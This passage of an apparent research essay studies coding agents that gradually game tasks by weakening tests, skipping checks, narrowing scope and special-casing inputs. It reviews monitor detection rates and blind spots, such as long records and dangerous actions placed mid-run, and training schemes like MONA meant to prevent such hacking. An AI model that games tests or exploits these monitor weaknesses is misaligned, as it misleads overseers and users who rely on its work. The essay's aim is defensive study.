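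Monitors were fairly good at identifying changed tests and code aimed at particular tests, which is encouraging for detecting weakened tests and blatant special cases. They did much worse when recognising the hack depended on intent or context. They also tended to dismiss very poor implementations as engineering deficiencies, even after Deshpande and colleagues gave them more specific instructions. They could easily dismiss a narrowed requirement in the same way.

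Monitors also often treated a user's acceptance of the work as permission for a hack, even when the user in the record had failed to notice it. But a user who hasn't noticed that the agent raised a time limit, for example, hasn't agreed to the change. Monitors were similarly lenient when the agent was open about a shortcut.

### What the record leaves out

The worst result comes from *BenchShield* (Zheng, Di and colleagues, 2026). They gave a model the task description, the agent's record and the final score, and asked whether the agent had gamed the task. The model was right 36.4% of the time. It missed 65% of the gaming runs and flagged 62.5% of the honest ones. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 40 runs of each kind.

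Zheng and colleagues conclude that the record alone doesn't contain enough evidence. It shows what the agent tried, but whether an attempt affected the score depends on the grader's code and on which files reached the grader. In one run, an agent that had to prove a theorem edited a stored build file and then abandoned the attempt, so the edit never reached the grader. The agent instead got full marks by including a setting in its submission that switched off the proof checker's central check.

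Something in the records probably also misled the monitor, perhaps because honest agents explore files and settings in ways that look suspicious. Missing evidence alone would have left it right about half the time on an even mix of honest and gaming runs, but it flagged honest runs more often than gaming ones. With 80 runs, a score this low is unlikely to be bad luck.

BenchShield itself also uses logs from the system that runs the agent and the grader, and it reached 96% accuracy with them. Comparing this with the 36% exaggerates the benefit of the logs, because the 96% comes from a different set of 144 runs and excludes 18 of them in which BenchShield gave no verdict. Counting those 18 as failures lowers the accuracy to 84%. In ordinary coding work, users already have much of the missing evidence because they can run the original tests on the finished code.

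Sometimes only the content and history of an edit show what the agent was doing. In another BenchShield case, an agent had to write a program to generate walking and jumping movements for a robot. The program also rewrote the robot's physical model so that its parts had almost no mass, which made nearly any movement pass. The automatic rules found no violation because every recorded action was an edit to a file the agent was allowed to write. A reviewer could find the tampering in the finished program, but the history also shows that the agent fixed a bug in the code that rewrote the model, which makes an innocent explanation much less likely.

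### Why the scores differ so much

Most of these results can be compared by macro F1, the metric TRACE uses. The figures for Terminal Wrench and BenchShield are calculated from their error rates, assuming equal numbers of gaming and honest runs. HackBench can't be included because it has no honest runs.

| Study | What the monitor judged | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Bercovich and colleagues | Full records of agents prompted to find exploits | 89% |
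| Bercovich and colleagues | The same runs without mentions of hacking | 78% |
| Bercovich and colleagues | Commands and output only | 67% |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Written conversations, in groups | 63% |
| Deshpande and colleagues | Written conversations, one at a time | 45% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Records without evidence from the grader | 36% |

The results probably vary mainly because gaming runs differed more clearly from honest ones in some studies than in others. In Terminal Wrench, the gaming runs came from agents looking for exploits and the legitimate runs came from agents that were not, whereas TRACE's honest runs were designed to resemble gaming. A clear standard also helps. Mohammadi's step judge compared each run with a written procedure and caught every fault of four types. Differences between the monitors matter too, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are both several releases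 old.

Gradual gaming differs little from honest work at any one point, so a monitor that reads only the record would probably score closer to the scores in the lower half of the table.

### What length costs

Even an obvious dangerous action is harder to find in a long record. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, 2026) added 800,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) of harmless activity to the start of records in which an agent did something dangerous, such as disabling a firewall. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 missed the dangerous actions 2 to 30 times as often as in the original records.

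Monitors did worst when the dangerous action was in the middle of the run. With 500,000 tokens before the action and 100,000 after it, a monitor that didn't reason before answering caught only 5% of cases. This weakness matters because the median first attempt at an exploit came 60% of the way through the runs that Zheng and colleagues studied.

Martin and Roger found two partial remedies. Checking the run repeatedly as it grows gives the monitor a chance to catch an action while it is still recent. Inserting reminders throughout the record helped with obvious attacks but not with subtle ones. All of the attacks took up only a short stretch of the record, and they expect that attacks spread over the whole run could be even harder to detect. Repeated checks might help less with gradual gaming, because some edits look harmless until a later one combines with them.

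Splitting the record has a similar drawback. When Li and colleagues screened runs for natural hacks, they divided each record into eight parts because this found the most hacks in a pilot. If a monitor divided the 60 steps of the invoicing run into eight equal parts, each of the six edits that mattered would fall in a different part. As the earlier calculation showed, a monitor that sums weak signals can in principle get more evidence of widespread gaming from a longer run. But a language model that reads a record and gives one verdict may not add up the evidence this way.

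The length of a record matters only if the record contains the evidence. In an experiment in *The Oversight Gap* (2026), the record lacked the deciding fact, and monitors were right about 50% of the time whether the record had 2 turns or 64. When the researchers supplied more information, five of the seven monitors held up better on long records, but two that had been almost perfect on short records fell to barely above chance. Their scores on short records did not predict this drop, so users have to test a monitor on records as long as the ones it will read. *Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) found that longer runs were no harder to judge, but it counted runs of 11 or more steps as long.

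### How to arrange the record

Giving a reviewer the whole record doesn't mean that the reviewer will read it. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory*, had agents write code for the 113 DeepSWE tasks, then compared the results with reference solutions to produce a list of 882 known problems. Review agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol tried to find these problems. They could always inspect the finished code and the changes, and most also had some form of the record:

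| What the reviewer had besides the code | Known problems found |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.03% |
| The full record | 25.87% |
| The full record, consulted only after a first look at the code | 27.08% |
| The full record, with instructions to pick out useful evidence first | 27.83% |
| Only the messages from the user and the agent | 29.03% |
| A map of questions linked to events in the record | 30.35% |

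Reviewers with the full record did worse than reviewers with only the messages, even though the full record contains those messages. The reviewers with the full record retrieved only about 10% of its text. More information can therefore lead to a worse review if the useful parts are hard to find.

The gain from reading the record instead of only the code is less certain, because reviewers who had only the code did not receive the task description. The others could find it in the record, so some of the improvement may come from knowing what the user had asked for. The comparison between the full record and the map doesn't have this problem, because both include the request.

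The reviewer makes the map by listing the requirements and writing questions before looking at the code. Each priority question links an event in the record to a place in the code and suggests a case that might fail. The reviewer then tests those cases and makes a separate pass through the code.

The record of a run can help reviewers decide what to test. In a task for cattrs, the data-conversion library discussed earlier, the agent said that its new conversion method would still respect custom rules set by developers. A reviewer checked this by setting a rule that always returned 999. The new method returned 1, so it had ignored the rule.

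The map helped particularly with problems that explained why the code failed its hidden tests. Reviews using the map found 40.40% of these problems, compared with 22.90% for reviews of the code alone, but there were only 51 such problems, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Reviews using the map also cost more, at a median of $1.13 to $2.06 each, depending on the setup, compared with $0.36 to $0.56. They did not replace ordinary reviews, either. In one setup, they found 58 known problems that reviews of the code alone had missed, but missed 28 that those reviews had found.

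Luo and colleagues measured defects in code, not gaming, and did not count how many of the reviewers' complaints were wrong. Their results still suggest a way to review a long run for gradual gaming. The reviewer would start with the user's request and the net difference from the baseline, then search the record for answers to specific questions. For the invoicing run, the reviewer could ask why the agent skipped the exchange-rate test, and whether that reason still held after the agent removed the lookup 25 steps later. Nobody seems to have tested whether reviewing this way helps detect gaming.

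## Can step-by-step feedback be designed to prevent the pattern?

Developers often train agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned more reward. The reward can come at the end of a run or after every step. Either kind can reinforce gradual gaming, so designers have to consider what the feedback measures as well as when it arrives.

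### One reward or many

Under outcome supervision, a run earns a single reward for its result. Under process supervision, each step earns its own reward. For a run τ of *T* steps:

Outcome supervision: total reward = R(τ)

Process supervision: total reward = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

If R is the share of tests passed, the invoicing run earns the full reward of 1, because all 79 tests that still ran passed. Outcome supervision also can't separate good steps from bad ones. *AgenticRag-R1* (2026) points out that it in effect credits each of a run's T steps with R/T, including the wrong ones. The branch for the tested refunds therefore earns 1/60, the same as the legitimate branch for yen.

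Process supervision rewards steps that look sound. Suppose a rater gives 0.9 to every step of the invoicing run because each comes with a sensible reason. An honest agent would have kept trying to repair the exchange-rate service at step 47, and the rater might give its failed attempts 0.4 each, in which case training would favour using the fixed table.

Adding up the step rewards also rewards agents for taking more steps. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), summation is a primary cause of hacking with process rewards, and using the lowest future reward instead substantially reduces it. This change helps when a run contains one bad step, but it would make things worse in this example, because the lowest score is 0.9 in the gaming run and 0.4 in the honest one.

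### What counts as a correct step

Much of the early work on process supervision concerned mathematics. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that outcome feedback produced correct final answers with fewer labels, while process feedback helped when the reasoning also had to be sound. They generally recommend process feedback unless there is a reliable and complete measure of the result. A test suite that the agent can edit is neither reliable nor complete, so their advice suggests using process feedback for coding agents.

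Lightman and colleagues followed in 2023 with *Let's Verify Step by Step*, which *PRO-Step* (2026) credits as the first demonstration that a model that checks each step can improve mathematical reasoning. *PRO-Step* also says that research on such models remains concentrated on formal reasoning, where logic determines whether a step is correct.

*AutoPRM* (2024) describes how annotators label a mathematical solution by comparing it with a standard solution and looking for the first significant error, meaning a step that is wrong or that prevents a right answer unless someone revises it. Steps before the error count as correct and later ones as incorrect. Coding agents rarely have a standard solution to compare against. In the invoicing run, the wider tolerance and the skipped test don't prevent a correct library, because the agent could still get every total and exchange rate right. An annotator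 might find the first significant error only at step 47.

Human labels are also expensive. Experts labelled every step in PRM800K, an early dataset of this kind, and *MM-PRM* (2025) calls that approach costly, slow and hard to scale. The usual automated alternative is to run many continuations from a step and score it by the share that succeed. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) notes that the correctness of an agent's action isn't clear-cut, so developers have to estimate it from eventual outcomes.

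If success means passing the tests, this method scores every step by that faulty proxy. Suppose 4 of 10 continuations pass before the agent widens the tolerance and 8 of 10 pass afterwards. The edit gets a high score because it weakened the tests.

### Outcome feedback need not be harder to learn from

A single score for 60 steps seems much less informative than 60 scores. But Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, proved that learning from outcomes need not require vastly more data. Their method searches for a step-reward function whose totals best match the recorded totals of many runs, then trains on the estimated step rewards. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of a new way of acting is at most of the order of

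H^(3/2) × √(C × log(M/δ) / n)

Here H is the number of steps per run, n is the number of recorded runs, and M is the number of candidate reward functions. C measures coverage and is large if the new agent often takes actions that are rare in the recorded runs.

The result allows the number of extra runs needed to grow as a power of the run's length. To keep the same bound, n has to grow with H³, so doubling the number of steps requires eight times as many runs if everything else stays the same. For long coding runs, that could still be a large difference in practice.

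The proof assumes that the recorded runs are independent samples from one fixed way of acting, and that the true reward function is among the candidates. It also assumes that both kinds of feedback give the true reward, so it excludes specification gaming. When R comes from a gameable test suite, the method learns step rewards that explain the test results, so it would reward the wider tolerance. Coverage is also a problem, because C is large for an agent that often weakens tests if the recorded agents seldom did. The theorem is about how much data each method needs, and it doesn't show which one resists gaming better.

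### Rewarding only what an overseer can foresee

The best argument for step-level approval is in *MONA* ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"), a 2025 paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind. The paper targets multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy that earns a high reward through at least two steps, each necessary but not enough alone. The invoicing run fits that definition because the agent needed several edits to get a clean test result.

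Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the reward for that step plus the expected rewards for all later steps:

Ordinary training: maximise rₜ + expected (rₜ₊₁ + … + r_T)

MONA: maximise rₜᴵ + rₜᴬ

In MONA, rₜᴵ is the immediate reward and rₜᴬ is the overseer's approval. Training works as follows:

1. The agent takes an action and receives any immediate reward.
2. An overseer, either a person or a model, estimates how much the action will help with the rest of the task. The overseer doesn't see what the agent does next or how the run ends.
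3. Training adjusts that action using only the immediate reward and the approval. Rewards from later steps have no effect on it.

The agent can still learn long plans, but only those whose steps the overseer expects to be useful. Farquhar and colleagues prove that training gives a MONA agent no incentive to influence later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to make its current action look good.

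### Writing tests, then code

One of their experiments closely resembles test weakening. An agent based on Gemini 1.5 Flash first wrote ten tests for a short programming problem, then wrote code to pass them. Another model scored the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of the agent's own tests it passed, minus a penalty for length. The researchers used 649 problems for training and 500 for evaluation, and repeated the training ten times with each method.

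Ordinary training and MONA used the same rewards and differed only in whether the reward for the code could influence how the agent wrote the tests. Suppose careful tests and trivial tests are all correct, so either set earns 0.1, the maximum quality reward for this step. The code then passes 70% of the careful tests or all of the trivial ones. Ignoring the length penalty, the total reward is 0.8 with careful tests and 1.1 with trivial ones, so ordinary training favours trivial tests. MONA gives the agent no incentive to prefer them, because it trains the test-writing step only on the 0.1 that either set earns.

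The agents behaved as this calculation predicts. After about 500 training steps, an agent under ordinary training had to write a function that sorts a list. It wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its function returned the list unchanged. The MONA agent's function sorted the list. Agents under ordinary training scored higher on their own tests, but MONA agents scored higher on held-out tests.

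The setting was artificial in that the researchers told the model to act as a "bad programmer", because it was already good at such problems and they wanted to leave room for improvement. They acknowledge that this instruction probably affected what the model learned.

Researchers have measured the effect in a longer task set in a small grid world. The agent is supposed to push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the game, but it can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in a second box. Using the original team's data, *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) reports that agents cheated in 91.5% of cases under ordinary training and 0.0% under MONA with an ideal overseer. The MONA agents did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

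Heath then replaced the ideal overseer with one that had learned to predict good and bad behaviour. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. The agent trained for at most a few thousand steps, compared with about a million in the original, so too little training may explain much of the failure. The result still shows that an agent can have a low cheating rate while accomplishing very little.

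### Does MONA stop a gradual drift?

MONA removes one reason for an agent to widen a tolerance: the tests will pass later. The agent may still have a reason to widen it, because reviewers tend to approve the edit itself.

In the earlier example, an agent raised a page's time limit eight times. If the overseer scores a small, well-explained increase at 0.8 and an uncertain attempt to make the page faster at 0.6, MONA will teach the agent to raise the limit every time, even though no increase depends on a later reward. An overseer who compares each limit with the baseline could reject the second increase, but then the overseer's standard would provide the protection, not the training rule.

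In a blog post about MONA, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah concede that the path to a multi-step hack might also be one that "seems best to humans at each step". They also found that MONA doesn't prevent hacks that fit within one step. Some agents wrote a function with a separate branch for each test, although the length penalty meant this brought no net gain in reward.

Scope reduction is harder to judge because the overseer may have no step at which to judge an omission until the agent submits the work. An overseer who compares the submission with the original request can then penalise the incomplete result. But under MONA, that penalty affects only the decision to submit, not the earlier steps in which the agent narrowed its plan.

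Letting overseers score each step by how the run turned out can bring back the problem MONA is meant to solve. In another experiment, an agent had to summarise loan applications and then decide on them without using the applicant's nationality. When the researchers based approval on the decisions a separate, fixed model made from the summaries, the agent learned to convey nationality through the summaries' tone. Overseers could probably still learn general lessons from past runs, such as to compare time limits with the baseline, without scoring an individual edit by its result.

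Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for early 2025 systems, because it can reduce performance and they thought developers could still detect most hacks. They intended it for more capable agents whose plans people can't evaluate.

### Approvals as precedents

Approval can also change an agent's behavior without training, if the agent sees what a reviewer accepted earlier. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested this on short ImpossibleBench problems, each with one faulty test. The instructions forbade special cases for test inputs and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete.

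In one experiment, teams of 4 or 16 agents running on GPT-5.6 Luna worked for three rounds and could read each other's earlier submissions. The software labelled a submission "accepted" if it passed the visible tests, without human approval. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% broke the rule, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

That contrast alone could partly reflect differences between problems, because a problem that tempts one agent may also tempt its teammates. Vaid therefore planted cheats in the record and varied the details:

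| What agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No accepted cheat, GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% |
| One accepted cheat, GPT-5.6 Luna | 96% |
| No accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 | 9% |
| One accepted cheat, GPT-4.1 | 86% |
| An accepted cheat whose acceptance an audit had reversed, GPT-5.6 Luna | 68% |

Reversing the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%, so the label matters. But agents also learn how to cheat from seeing the cheats. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the agents who then saw them still cheated.

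The condition closest to a single long run presented the accepted cheat as the agent's own earlier work, and 72 of 84 agents cheated. All 84 cheated when the same cheat appeared under a teammate's name. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more often on a second problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record).

These results suggest that a reviewer who approves a wider tolerance at step 14 may make further loosening more likely. This is an inference, because Vaid's agents broke an explicit rule in a short task and did not receive a reasoned approval of a small edit. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that an earlier study, *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*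 (2026), found that an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' hacks far more often than GPT-5.5 did. The earlier study also found that agents' reasoning omitted the hacks or presented them as legitimate.

The timing of a check matters too. After a warning from an honest teammate, 20% of agents still cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if it was already marked as accepted in the record. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests. For a long coding run, that would mean checking a test edit against the baseline before approving it, because a later correction may not fully undo the precedent.

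### Comparing practical schemes

Nobody appears to have compared feedback schemes on gradual gaming. The table estimates the human labour for 1,000 runs of 60 steps, assuming 39 seconds per step, five minutes per plan or milestone, and an hour per whole run. The 39-second figure is the median time with a full log in the approval study by Hossain and colleagues.

| Scheme | What people judge | Labour | Main weakness |
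|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every step | 60,000 steps | 650 hours | Acceptable steps can still add up to gaming |
| Plan approval | 1,000 plans | 83 hours | The agent can depart from the plan |
| Four milestone reviews per run | 4,000 comparisons with the baseline | 333 hours | Problems between reviews can shape later work |
| Step rewards gated by a final check | Nothing, once a step-scoring model exists | Mostly computing | A gamed final check still earns the reward |
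| Whole-run ratings of a 5% sample | 50 runs | 50 hours | Most runs receive no rating |

Plan approval takes little effort and addresses scope reduction before the agent has built anything. People seem to use it, since Claude Code users reject 39% of plans. But a plan for the invoicing library is unlikely to mention a test's rounding tolerance. The approved requirements also have to stay fixed. Asking the agent for advice on the requirements, as in the adviser-role remedy, could reveal questionable interpretations of them before the user approves the plan.

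Milestone reviews catch more because the reviewer sees actual changes. If the invoicing run were reviewed after steps 15, 30, 45 and 60, the reviewer would find the wider tolerance at the first review and the skipped test at the second. At the last review, the reviewer would see the fixed exchange-rate table alongside the skipped test that should have detected it. As with the time limit, every review has to compare the changes with the original baseline.

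Frequent reviews limit planning across steps, but wider spacing lets a reviewer see more edits together. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as an overseer can evaluate accurately. In their grid world, letting rewards influence actions further back improved performance but also made cheating more likely. If the milestone reward is just the number of tests passed, each milestone is outcome supervision on a smaller scale, with the same weakness.

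### Step rewards behind a final check

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) combined the two kinds of reward automatically. For each mathematics problem, the model writes several solutions, and a program checks the final answers. If some are right and others wrong, training uses only the results of that check. If all are wrong, training uses scores from a process reward model. It credits each step with the sum of its own score and all later ones, then compares that sum with the average for the same problem. If all are right, training doesn't use the step scores.

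The step scores matter often, because the two models initially failed every attempt on 42% to 46% of the problems in the training set. Averaged over six mathematics benchmarks, the models gave these shares of correct answers:

| Reward during training | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 24.8% | 42.0% |
| Step scores only, multiplied together | 10.0% | 40.9% |
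| VeriGate | 27.8% | 43.6% |

VeriGate gained 3.0 and 1.6 percentage points over feedback on final answers alone. Agrawal and colleagues report average relative gains of about 20% and 12%, but most of those gains come from small benchmarks with low starting scores.

The VeriGate paper's clearest evidence concerns the danger of step scores. On hard problems, training on step scores alone raised those scores quickly while correctness stayed almost flat. The resulting solutions averaged 0.51 from the process reward model used in training but 0.03 from a different one. VeriGate's solutions averaged 0.20 and 0.14 from the same two models. Training on step scores alone had taught the model to write solutions that one reward model scored highly, much as a coding agent might learn which explanations get its edits approved.

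VeriGate depends on a final check that the model can't change. Suppose a coding agent makes eight attempts. Seven are honest and fail, and one passes because it skipped a test. Because the results are mixed, VeriGate would ignore the step scores and reinforce skipping the test. The final check would have to run the original tests, preferably with held-out tests and a requirement ledger. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) lists a method for code, Posterior-GRPO, that makes the reward for reasoning depend on the result of running the code. This method would need an equally trustworthy check.

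### Rating a sample of whole runs

Reviewers can rate whole runs thoroughly because they need only a sample. If an agent games the specification in 2% of runs, a random sample of 50 runs has about a 36% chance of including none of them. Reviewers need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of including at least one. If they recognise only 60% of the gaming runs they read, they need about 250 for a 95% chance of finding at least one.

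Using these ratings as a training penalty is harder. If 5% of runs are sampled and 60% of gaming in them is detected, a gaming run has a 3% chance of a penalty, so the penalty must be more than 33 times what the agent gains by gaming to deter it. With penalties that large, each false alarm would severely penalise a run that involved no gaming. The rating also doesn't identify which steps to discourage, so an outcome-based method would penalise the yen branch along with the refund branch.

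A small sample is therefore more useful for checking the other schemes. If milestone reviewers approve nearly everything but raters keep finding weakened tests in the sample, the reviews need a stricter comparison with the baseline.
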